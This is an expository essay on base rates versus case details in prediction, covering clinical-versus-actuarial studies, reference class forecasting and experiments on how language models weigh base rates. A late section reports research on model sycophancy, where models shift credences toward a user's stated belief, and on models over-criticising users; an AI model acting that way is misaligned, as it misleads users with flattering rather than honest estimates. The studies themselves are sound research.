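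The weights a formula gives its cues matter little. Suppose two cues have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. If one formula gives the first cue three times as much weight as the second, and another weights them equally, their scores will have a correlation of 0.96, so they will rank most cases in nearly the same order. Bishop and Trout's *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* describes a 1974 demonstration by Dawes and Corrigan, who gave the cues random weights, making sure only that each counted in the right direction. The resulting formulas still beat the experts.

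Experts lose accuracy by being inconsistent. Suppose a psychologist's way of weighing the cues, applied consistently, would produce scores that correlate 0.50 with the outcome. If fatigue, mood and the order of the cases add random variation with half the variance of those scores, the correlation falls to 0.41, although the psychologist knows as much as before. Goldberg showed this effect in 1970 by fitting a formula to each of 29 psychologists' judgements. Bishop and Trout report that 26 of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they modelled.

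More information doesn't necessarily improve predictions. In a 1943 study that Grove and Meehl describe, counsellors predicted college students' first-year grades after interviewing them and reading their results on several tests and an eight-page form. An equation that used only an aptitude score and school grades did about as well for women and better for men. Bishop and Trout cite several studies in which an unstructured interview made people's predictions worse, and Grove and colleagues also found that experts did relatively badly when they had interview data. Reading a preprint author's long account of how the discovery came about may similarly fail to help an AI system judge the claim.

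For the preprint, a judge could start with a simple tally, giving one point each for a plan published in advance, a large sample, a second dataset and a plausible comparison group. Even without a record of past outcomes, the judge can guess that each of these counts in a claim's favour. But the tally only ranks claims. To turn a score of three out of four into a probability, the judge needs to know how often claims with that score have proved true.

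### Broken-leg cases

An expert can notice facts that a formula leaves out, and Meehl gave the best-known example. Suppose a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the researcher learns that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would then lower the estimate. Cases where the formula omits a rare, decisive fact are now called broken-leg cases. Each such fact is unusual, but there are many kinds, so together they could affect a good share of cases.

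Experts who are free to override a rule usually do worse than the rule. When Leli and Filskov showed clinicians a rule's result for each patient, the clinicians' accuracy rose to between 68% and 75%, but they would have reached 83% by copying the rule. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who set bail with the help of an algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random.

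Grove and Meehl explain why the earlier comparisons imply that most of experts' departures from a rule are mistakes. When a prediction is yes or no, the expert and the rule score the same on every case where they agree, so whichever is right more often when they disagree does better overall. In those comparisons, that was seldom the expert.

Experts may judge broken legs (rare, decisive facts that the rule leaves out) correctly, but many of their disagreements with the rule arise only because they weigh the same facts inconsistently. In an invented set of 100 cases, the rule is right in 70, and an expert disagrees with it in 20. Four of those 20 involve a broken leg, and the expert is right in all four. In the other 16, the expert is right four times and the rule 12 times.

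| Policy | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 70 |
| Follow the expert in every case | 66 |
| Follow the expert only for broken legs | 74 |
| Ignore broken legs but follow the expert in the other 16 disagreements | 62 |

Grove and Meehl worried that advising experts to disregard unusual facts could make them less accurate if their everyday inconsistency continued. They thought experts should probably follow the formula by default and set a high threshold for overriding it, though in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

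The hip cast is convincing because anyone can see that the professor is wearing it, and everyone knows that it makes going out difficult. Most reasons for overriding a rule fail at least one of these conditions. A table in the preprint showing equal numbers of illnesses in two groups of the same size would meet both, because any reader can compare the numbers and they contradict the claim that the drug halves the risk. A persuasive explanation of how the drug works would not meet both, because it may be wrong and many drugs with good explanations fail.

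A few people override algorithms well. According to the working-paper version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the remaining 10% of bail judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Nobody could have identified them by their confidence, since the judges who overrode it badly presumably thought they had good reasons too. Meehl's answer to a clinician who insisted that "this one is different" was to keep count of how often such hunches proved right. An AI system could do the same by recording the base rate it started from, which fact made it depart from that rate, and the outcome.

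### Predictions from theory

Dawes, Faust and Meehl allow a further exception for predictions that rest on a well-supported theory. Astronomers forecast an eclipse from the motions of the Earth and the Moon, which they can measure very accurately, rather than from the share of past days that had one. Few predictions about patients or parolees rest on comparable theory and measurements, so the comparisons with psychologists and parole boards provide little evidence about claims in physics or mathematics.

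In these fields, the details of a claim can outweigh almost any base rate. Suppose that 1% of proofs of famous conjectures by unknown authors are correct, and an AI system skims one and finds no error. If a skim would pass every correct proof and a fifth of the wrong ones, the probability that this proof is correct rises only to about 5%. If a proof-checking program then accepts every step, and would accept fewer than one in 10,000 wrong proofs, the probability is at least 99%. The author's obscurity no longer matters, though someone should still confirm that the program checked the same statement the author announced. A judge who still said 1% would make the same mistake as someone who expected Professor X at the cinema.

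Theory can count just as heavily against a claim. A judge can reject a machine that produces more energy than it consumes without finding out how many earlier machines failed, because conservation of energy has held up in so many precise tests. But the judge has to apply the theory to the specific case, by identifying the step where the claim contradicts conservation of energy. Rejecting the claim because it reads like crank physics is a class-based judgement with no measured base rate.

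Judging the drug preprint is much more like predicting parole outcomes than predicting eclipses, because a drug's mechanism is a poor guide to its effect in patients. A mechanism rarely justifies ignoring the reference class, but it might justify moving the claim to a more favourable one if someone has measured how often claims with similar mechanisms turn out to be true.

### Whether the formula wins by definition

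Recht accepts the results of these studies but calls the contest "a rigged game". He groups cases with identical recorded data and assumes that every case in a group must receive the same prediction. Under the Brier score, the best such prediction is the group's base rate, because that makes the calibration error zero. Recht shows that under any other score that averages over cases, the best prediction again depends only on that rate. Choosing such a score therefore settles in advance which kind of method is best, which Recht calls "metrical determinism". A clinician who spots a broken leg gets credit only through the average, which also counts every false alarm.

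The mathematics is correct for an ideal predictor that already knows every group's base rate. Real formulas have to estimate these rates from past cases, and an expert could in principle estimate them better. Many of the formulas that beat the experts were also far from ideal, such as Burgess's count of favourable factors. In most of Grove and Meehl's studies, the experts had information that the formula lacked, so the assumption of equal data didn't hold and the argument didn't rule out the experts predicting better.

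Experts sometimes predict better than formulas. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combined 12 studies of patients in their first 24 hours of intensive care and found that doctors predicted deaths more accurately than scoring systems did. It measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of predicting death for patients who died with the odds for those who lived. The doctors' ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems, with a margin of error from 1.19 to 3.08. One likely reason is that doctors at the bedside see things that the scoring systems don't record. The usual advantage of formulas is therefore an empirical finding, and it may not hold when their data leave out too much.

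Recht argues more persuasively that comparisons of formulas with experts cover only questions that have a few possible answers, rely on machine-readable data, and measure success on average. Whether a claim is true fits these limits fairly well, but they exclude questions such as what is wrong with a study and what experiment would settle the matter. A user may get more from answers to those questions than from any probability.

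Average scores can also hide the value of finding a rare truth. Suppose that one of 1,000 long-shot claims is true. A judge who gives each claim a probability of 0.1% has a Brier score of about 0.0010. A second judge reads them all, gives three claims, including the true one, a probability of one third each, and gives the rest zero. That judge scores about 0.0007. The difference looks negligible, although the second judge has reduced the number of claims worth testing from 1,000 to three. Anyone who evaluates an AI system on claims like these should also report how many true claims it singled out, and how many false ones.

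Recht also warns that formulas go out of date as the cases change. Medical risk scores, for example, can stay in use for decades after they stop working well. If polished preprints become easier to write, polish will be weaker evidence of quality, and a formula fitted to older preprints will rate new ones too highly.

### Forecasting projects from past projects

People have used class-based forecasts most deliberately for large projects. Daniel Kahneman often told the story of a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum in the 1970s. Its members, including an expert on curricula, estimated that they would finish in about two years. The expert then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and took eight years.

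In 1979, Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a way to correct intuitive forecasts. The forecaster chooses a class of similar projects, finds out how they turned out, and makes an intuitive estimate for the new one. The forecaster then shrinks that estimate towards the class average, and shrinks it more if such estimates have been poor predictors in the past. For example, suppose railways have overrun their budgets by 45% on average, and a planner expects the next one to overrun by 5%. If planners' expectations have a correlation of 0.2 with the results and vary about as much as the results do, the corrected forecast is 45 + 0.2 × (5 − 45), or 37%.

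*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2002) compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. These errors can't all be bad luck, since luck would produce about as many underruns as overruns. Planners may be optimistic, or may understate costs to win approval. Correcting forecasts based on past results works in either case, as long as planners don't respond by lowering their initial estimates.

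One of the first official uses of reference class forecasting was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. The promoters estimated a cost of £255 million and added an allowance that brought it to about £320 million. Judging by earlier rail projects, a budget of £400 million would have an 80% chance of being enough. The city opened a single shortened line in 2014 at a cost of £776 million. This was a different line from the one in the forecast, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but it suggests that the £400 million figure was closer than the promoters' estimate and still too low.

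Project planners have advantages that someone judging a preprint lacks. Nearly every completed project has a final cost that can be compared directly with the forecast, while most drug claims never get a decisive test. Planners also agree fairly well about what counts as a railway. It is harder to agree on whether a drug claim is "trawled" or "laboratory-supported", and that choice can change the verdict.

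### Where a language model falls

A language model doesn't count as a formula just because it is a computer program. Under Dawes, Faust and Meehl's definition, a method is actuarial only if it is automatic and rests on empirically established relations between the data and the outcome. Grove and Meehl make the same distinction when they say that a computer-printed interpretation of a test isn't necessarily a statistical prediction. If programmers write a psychologist's hunches into software, the result is automated clinical judgement.

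Developers train language models mainly to predict text and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. This teaches the models a great deal about which claims have proved true, but the probability a model gives a new drug claim isn't calculated from records of how claims with similar features fared in later trials. In this respect, the model resembles a very well-read expert. It would work more like an actuarial formula if someone recorded the probabilities it gave to many new claims, waited for the outcomes, and replaced each probability with the rate at which claims given that probability proved true.

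Like psychologists, language models can also be inconsistent, whereas a formula gives the same answer to the same data regardless of format. *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same hospital records in five formats, including comma-separated values and prose. The models' accuracy varied with the format, and the best format differed between models.

The main part of that study compared 15 language models with six conventional statistical methods on seven outcomes for intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The conventional methods learned from thousands of the hospital's patients and ran with default settings. The language models received each patient's data and a direct question. The table gives the best result from each group for five of the outcomes in the older of two datasets. The measure is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen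 patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Outcome | Best conventional method | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Stay of more than 14 days | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Early admission to intensive care | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.52 |

No language model beat the best conventional method on any outcome, with one narrow exception on a different measure. Showing the models worked examples often helped but didn't close the gap. Recalibrating the probabilities wouldn't have closed it either, because the gap was on a measure that depends only on how a model ranks patients. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, *ClinicalBench*, in which conventional methods also did better.

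Much stronger models have since replaced all 15, so these gaps are a poor guide to current systems. The pattern across outcomes is more informative. The language models came closest to the conventional methods in predicting death, where general medical knowledge helps a lot. They performed close to chance on readmission, which probably depends more on local habits and on facts missing from the first day's records. Only the conventional methods had learned from the hospital's outcomes, so the comparison partly tested which methods had the relevant base rates. A current model that can write and run code could fit the statistical formula itself using the hospital's file, which would make its predictions actuarial.

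A study from 1941 suggests another way to combine judgement with a formula. Wittman's scale for predicting the results of electroshock therapy added up 30 ratings, some of them highly impressionistic, from psychiatric examinations and patients' histories. According to figures reproduced by Grove and Meehl, the scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the right one of five outcome categories, while the psychiatric staff's overall judgement was right for about 45%. Psychiatrists were useful for observing patients, but the scale was better at combining the observations. A language model could similarly rate a preprint's comparison group, sample and statistical analysis, and a formula fitted to replication results could then convert the ratings into a probability. Such a formula would have to use only a few ratings, because there are only a few hundred replicated claims to fit it to, and it would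 need a separate test on medical claims before anyone relied on it for the drug.

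## Experiments on how language models use base rates and case details

The hospital comparison measured how well language models predict, but not how they weigh a base rate against the details of a case. Researchers study this by changing either the base rate or the details and keeping the other the same. Many of their tasks come from psychology experiments on people.

### A description against a base rate

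The classic task is the lawyer–engineer problem, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, includes a version of it. In the problem, psychologists have interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, all successful, and written a short description of each. Participants read one description, chosen at random. Jack is a 45-year-old married father of four. He is careful, ambitious and fairly conservative, and has no interest in politics or social questions. He spends most of his spare time on his many hobbies, which include carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants estimate the probability that Jack is one of the 30 engineers. Other participants read the same description but are told that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

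Neither version has a single correct answer, because nobody knows how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers. But the two answers must stand in a fixed relation. The description has the same likelihood ratio in both versions, while the starting odds are 3:7 in one and 7:3 in the other, so the final odds should differ by a factor of about 5.4. Someone who says 50% in the first version should say about 84% in the second. The average answers in *Twin-2K-500* were 52% and 68%, a factor of about 2. People used the base rate, but apparently too little. (Averaging exaggerates the neglect somewhat, because people also disagree about how telling the description is.)

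Later versions increase the conflict between the base rate and the description. *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning* (2026) describes an event with 996 lawyers and 4 engineers. A description would have to be 249 times as common among engineers as among lawyers for the person described to be equally likely to be either.

These puzzles provide the class, its exact rate and a guarantee that the case is a random member, which removes the hardest part of the judgment. Solving them shows that a model can combine a rate with a description, but not that it can find the right class for a preprint.

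Current models are good at the arithmetic. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a file of past cases, each with a known outcome and up to five yes-or-no features, and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. In a separate task, the models had to choose an action given the stated costs of different mistakes. With one feature or none, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no costly errors when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 often chose actions that didn't fit the probabilities it had stated. Even when given the probability, it chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time.

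Errors appeared when there were more features, mostly in the probabilities, probably because of the reference class the models chose. In these files the outcome depended only on how many features a case had, and each file contained 50 cases for each number, but the prompt didn't mention this. A model could compare a new case with two of the five features to all 50 cases with two, or only to the roughly five cases with the same two. If the rate among the 50 is 40%, a group of five will have a rate of 20% or less about a third of the time. When Sun and colleagues scored the answers against the rate for exact matches, the errors shrank. The models may have been following something like Reichenbach's rule, choosing the narrowest class even when it was too small to be reliable.

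That task has no detail like Jack's mathematical puzzles to compete with the recorded rates. In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) tested this conflict on models that have since been replaced. Their problem is about Jason, one of 100 successful professors. In one version 75 of the professors are computer scientists, in the other 25 are, and the rest work in the humanities. The odds that Jason is a computer scientist should differ between the versions by a factor of 9. The table gives each model's factor for three descriptions of Jason.

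| Model | Typical of neither field | Typical of computer science | Typical of the humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Large | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

When the description was uninformative, four of the six models used the base rate almost perfectly. When it fit a typical member of either field, the rate barely affected the answers of any of the six. GPT-4o gave Jason a 74% chance of being a computer scientist when a quarter of the professors were computer scientists, and 78% when three quarters were. If 74% was right in the first case, the second answer should have been 96%.

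Changing one word of the request, from "indicate" the probability to "compute" it, led the models to work through Bayes' rule and correct the error. This result and those of Sun and colleagues suggest that a model that routinely reasons before answering would do better. But neither experiment shows how a current model handles a vivid description when it isn't asked to compute anything.

Older results on simpler problems also depended on the model. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) put ten questions about beliefs, including one on base-rate neglect, to twelve models from 2023 and 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. GPT-4 showed almost no base-rate neglect on a medical screening problem, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human like cognitive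 errors in medical reasoning*.

A model may also do well on a famous puzzle because the puzzle was in its training data. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a specialised model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. One question was whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more probable, because it requires the first to be true. Jev was right all 500 times on the well-known version and wrong all 500 times on an adapted version, where its average confidence was about 95%. Across 30 more tasks of this type, it made the same error in 54% of 15,000 responses.

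Jev makes fast judgements by design, so its failure rate is weak evidence about general models that reason at length. The contrast between the two versions is also a reason to be cautious about the tests themselves. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* similarly notes that GPT-4 made fewer such errors than earlier models, but that it is unclear whether models have become competent or only avoid particular traps. The error also matters for new claims, because an added detail, such as how a drug works, can make a claim sound more believable while making it less probable.

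### Recalling a base rate and using one

Jason's problem states the base rate, so a wrong answer can't come from a missing rate. A model that reads the preprint has to supply the rate itself, so it can also fail by not recalling it. Someone can remedy that by looking up the rate and putting it in the prompt, but this won't help if the model already has the rate and goes by resemblance anyway.

Li and Rui found both failures in another experiment. They described a graduate student called Adam to five models and asked for the probabilities that he studied agricultural and veterinary science, business, or computer science. The description resembled a student of agriculture, but by the models' own estimates, business students were 4 to 10 times as common. When Li and Rui asked separately how probable such a description was for students inside and outside each field, the models' answers implied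 a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the description should hardly have moved them from the base rates. Instead, they gave the highest probabilities to agriculture, the rarest field. Their probabilities correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 with their ratings of how similar Adam was to a student in each field.

Li and Rui then rewrote the prompt four times, each time insisting more strongly on Bayes' rule. At first, GPT-4o acknowledged the rule but still judged by resemblance. With the last prompt, it did the calculation but used the wrong base rate. When asked directly, it had said that 2% to 4% of graduate students were in agriculture, yet in the calculation it used figures between 10% and 30%. With a likelihood ratio of 3, raising the base rate from 3% to 20% raises the resulting probability from about 8% to 43%.

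A judge can reduce this risk by asking the model for the base rate in a separate conversation, before giving it the details, and then using that figure in the calculation. For the preprint, though, the model may have no figure to recall, because nobody has measured how often claims about repurposed drugs hold up. A confident answer of "about 5%" would be an estimate or made up. The experiments with professors and students can't reveal this problem, because someone has counted the members of those groups.

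A model can also make the base rate irrelevant by treating a detail as conclusive. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. Their final answers were close to what Bayes' rule required. But in at least 99% of trials, they had put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly 0%. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the answer 100% regardless of the base rate, so the task barely tests whether the models used it.

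The order of the questions also mattered. When Claude first had to state the chance of a nurse performing surgery, it gave a probability of 100% in all 210 trials. When that question came last, the median probability it gave was 95%. Few details of a preprint are as decisive as the fact that someone performed surgery, and a model that writes "a false claim would never look like this" has implicitly discarded the base rate.

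### Asking for base rates in the prompt

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to start from a base rate. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The models forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about events such as elections, wars and share prices. All the questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the others added an instruction or changed the wording. One told the model to start from how often similar events had happened in the past, then adjust for the circumstances of the case.

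| Instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Reason from frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select an answer | +0.033 |

None of the improvements was statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts, but both of the losses were. The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, and a forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. If real, the 0.011 improvement from the base-rate prompts would have increased the models' advantage over that forecaster by at least a quarter, but 100 questions were too few to establish an effect of that size. The two prompts also produced the lowest average forecasts, 43% compared with 45% for the control, so some of the gain may come from saying "no" slightly more often.

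It seems strange that asking for Bayesian reasoning made forecasts worse, since Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine a rate with evidence. The Brier score can be rearranged to show what went wrong. Let d be the distance of a forecast from 50%, counted as positive if the forecast leaned towards the outcome that occurred and negative if it leaned away. Then

Brier score = 0.25 + average of d² − average of d

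The d² term penalizes forecasts for being far from 50%, and the last term rewards them for leaning towards the right answer. The averages and spreads that Schoenegger and colleagues report imply that the Bayesian prompt raised the penalty from about 0.036 to 0.063, an increase that accounts for nearly all of the loss of 0.030. The models' forecasts moved further from 50% without leaning more towards the right answers. This may be because the models invented likelihood ratios for several overlapping facts and multiplied them as if the facts were independent, which double-counts the evidence.

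All four models answered without a separate reasoning stage. In a follow-up, Schoenegger and colleagues tested longer prompts and two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and again found no prompt that reliably helped. More recent models may respond differently. It is also unclear how far the result applies to claims about existing facts, because a forecaster can often look up how often a share price has risen over a week, but someone judging a claim about a drug rarely has such a record.

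General warnings about bias have had mixed results. Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor, which made their answers modestly more rational. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested debiasing prompts on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on a group of judgement tasks that included base-rate problems.

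### Teaching a model the marks of false claims

Another approach is to tell the model what false claims usually look like. Persuasion tactics, such as frightening the reader or borrowing an expert's authority, are class cues that may be more common in misinformation, but an alarming claim can be true. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn these cues without becoming suspicious of everything.

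The study began with 214,646 claims that fact-checkers in 51 languages had examined between 2019 and early 2024. GPT-4o labelled the tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted the labels into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Claims that alleged a conspiracy were especially likely to also use fear and fabricated information.

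These figures give only half of a likelihood ratio, because more than three quarters of the claims in the database were false or misleading. Fact-checkers concentrate on doubtful claims. To know how much an appeal to authority should count against a claim, someone judging it also needs to know how often true claims appeal to authority, and news reports regularly quote officials and experts.

Guo and colleagues turned the results into a briefing on the tactics, with a reminder that using a persuasion tactic doesn't make a claim false. They tested the briefing on 280 claims about events after the model's training data ended. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims, and the researchers compiled the 40 true ones from news outlets and official sources. GPT-4o-mini rated each claim's believability from 1 to 7 while role-playing 50 American adults profiled in the *Twin-2K-500* survey. The table gives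 the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Gap between true and false claims |
|---|---|
| No briefing | 0.77 |
| A prompt to consider accuracy | 0.77 |
| The reminder alone | 1.00 |
| The tactics alone | 1.61 |
| The tactics and the reminder | 2.06 |

The full briefing lowered the average rating of false claims from 3.25 to 2.63 and raised that of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69. Without a briefing, a true claim had a 68% chance of getting a higher rating than a false one. The tactics raised that chance to about 82%, and adding the reminder barely changed it. So the tactics improved the model's ability to tell true claims from false ones (its resolution), while the reminder mainly changed how far apart it rated them.

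The briefing helped most with false claims on which GPT-4o-mini reported no reliable factual basis, where the gap grew by 1.38, from 0.28 to 1.66. For false claims where it reported some general knowledge of the topic, the gap started at 1.27 and grew by 1.19.

Without the reminder, a briefing can make a model worse at telling true claims from false ones, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Guo and colleagues scored the model only on claims for which it reported no factual basis. The gap between its average ratings of true and false claims was 0.88 with no briefing and 1.96 with the full one. Briefing it on the tactics alone reduced the gap to 0.44, because it applied the warning signs to true claims as well. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims didn't fall.

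Some features of the design may have made the gains larger than they would be elsewhere. Models that received the tactics had to name the ones they detected before rating a claim, so they analysed it more than models that rated it straight away. This extra analysis can't explain all of the gains, since Gemini did the same analysis without the reminder and got worse. GPT-4o also wrote all the false claims, while people wrote the true ones, so the briefing may partly have helped the evaluators recognise GPT-4o's way of inventing news. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the briefing on falsehoods written by people.

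The effect on people was much smaller. In a preregistered experiment, 749 American adults received one of the same four briefings or none, and rated 20 of the claims. The full briefing widened the average gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which wasn't statistically significant. It widened the gap by 0.42 points (margin of error 0.03 to 0.80) on claims whose topics people said were unfamiliar, but made almost no difference on familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was practically the same in every group, so the briefing didn't make people cynical. These results need caution because people reported their familiarity after reading the briefing, and fewer of those who received the tactics finished the study (85%, compared with 92%).

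Writers of false claims can learn the tactics too. When Guo and colleagues gave the playbook to a model that was generating misinformation, the average believability rating from simulated readers with no briefing rose from 2.68 to 2.94. Giving the readers the full briefing more than offset this increase. However, the test contained only false claims, so a reader that doubted everything would have scored just as well.

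Such a briefing might help in judging a breathless press release about the preprint's drug. It would help less with the preprint itself, because careful and careless authors may write in the same dry style.

### Past cases in front of the model

A system can also look up similar past cases and show them to the model. Each past case provides two kinds of information, its outcome and how it compares with the new case. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. In the study, models decided on requests for refunds, repairs and similar benefits under nine written policies, including Airbnb's and Apple's. The researchers chose 65 requests that were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and wrote near-copies of each to serve as past cases.

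In one request, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after about ten minutes. DeepSeek approved it in three of six attempts when given no past cases. The researchers then added three past cases with weak grounds for a refund, such as a guest who had left the hot tap running for an hour. DeepSeek refused the new request every time when all three past cases were marked as refused, and approved it every time when the researchers changed only those decisions to approvals.

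Without the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved the request in all six attempts when it appeared next to the three weak cases. Next to three strong cases, such as a flat with no running water, the request looked weak by comparison, and DeepSeek refused it every time, calling the problem a minor inconvenience.

The table shows the average change in the approval rate, in percentage points, over all 65 requests. The first column of figures compares past cases labelled "approve" with the same cases labelled "deny". The second compares strong past cases with weak ones, without labels.

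| Model | Effect of favourable recorded decisions | Effect of stronger facts, no decisions shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39 | −24 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28 | −22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11 | −27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 (not significant) | −19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23 | −20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4 (not significant) | −13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3 (not significant) | −27 |

The largest Claude and GPT models were not drawn towards the recorded decisions, but strong past cases still made every model stricter. Yao and colleagues give two possible explanations. The model may infer what the new case lacks from what the strong ones have, or the strong cases may raise its standard for approval. The data don't distinguish between them.

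DeepSeek took account of how similar the past cases were. When these were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of their labels fell from about 40 points to 6, which was not distinguishable from zero. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide the outcome reduced the effect of the labels from 39 points to 22. When a keyword search chose the cases from a store, reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approvals by 25 points towards the false decisions.

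Ignoring the recorded decisions was reasonable in this task because the written policy overrode them. Ignoring past outcomes would be a mistake when judging the preprint, because no written policy settles whether a drug works, and the base rate consists of the outcomes of similar claims. The experiment doesn't show whether the larger models would also disregard outcomes that were real evidence.

The effect of the facts is more worrying for such a system. Suppose it retrieves three famous successes in drug repurposing and shows the model only the original papers. If the same contrast occurs, the preprint will look weak beside them, and the model will lower its credence for a reason unrelated to how often such claims hold up. Three weak papers could have the opposite effect. If the system chose cases by a fixed rule instead of by fame and showed their outcomes, the model would at least have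 a sample from which to estimate a rate.

### Changing only who holds the belief

The source of a claim is another cue to its reference class, and researchers can test its effect by changing who is said to believe the claim while keeping the claim the same. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily with the user. A model estimated the probability of an outcome when no opinion was mentioned, when an unnamed person predicted the outcome, or when the user predicted it. The tasks were to forecast how a conversation would end, to judge whether an action was moral, and to judge whether it was acceptable in a given culture.

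Testing the model with a belief held by an unnamed person is an important control, because someone's opinion can be real evidence. For example, a model might give a claim a probability of 30%, and estimate that 60% of people would believe it if it were true and 40% if it were false. One person's belief therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability to 39%. If the model gives 39% when an unnamed person holds the belief and 60% when the user does, only the extra 21 points are sycophancy, provided the model has no information that makes the user a better judge.

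Atwell and colleagues found such extra shifts across several models. They also compared each model's answers with those Bayes' rule gives from the model's own stated probabilities. Sycophancy usually increased the error in models that already overreacted to evidence, but it could reduce the error by accident in models that underreacted.

A user who pastes in the preprint and writes "I think this is right" may therefore get a higher credence from the model than one who asks about the same paper neutrally. To measure how much weight a model gives to an unknown author, rather than to the user, a researcher could show it the same preprint under different names and institutions, and compare the change in credence with how often papers from each group have held up. Without that record, the researcher could tell that the author's name affected the model's credence, but not whether the effect was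 too large.

When the class is a group of people, a model may also criticise the use of a base rate. In the study by Vitali and Banaji, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers close to Bayes' rule when judging which person was the doctor. But when they evaluated someone who had made the same kind of judgement, they criticised that person's competence and morality more harshly than people did in an earlier experiment. There are good moral reasons to be careful about judging individuals by their sex, but a model that extends this disapproval to classes of claims could criticise a user for doubting a preprint with one significant result while itself giving the preprint's claim a low probability.

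## Model judgements checked against known outcomes

To tell whether a model's credences in new claims are too low or too high, researchers have to compare many of them with what turned out to be true. They choose questions whose answers the model can't have seen, ask for predictions, and score them against the outcomes. They can run a live test, asking about the future and waiting for the results, or a backtest, asking about results that came out after the model's training data ended. A live test of claims like the preprint's would mean collecting hundreds of them and waiting years for trials, so most researchers run backtests.

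### How answers leak into a backtest

A backtest measures judgement only if nothing gives the answers away. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several leaks. A search engine restricted to pages from before 2020 returned articles about American elections for the query "jan 6", a date that meant little in politics until 2021. Developers' stated cutoff dates are also unreliable. GPT-4o normally gave no information about events after October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it described a summit held that month. (It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed the meeting.)

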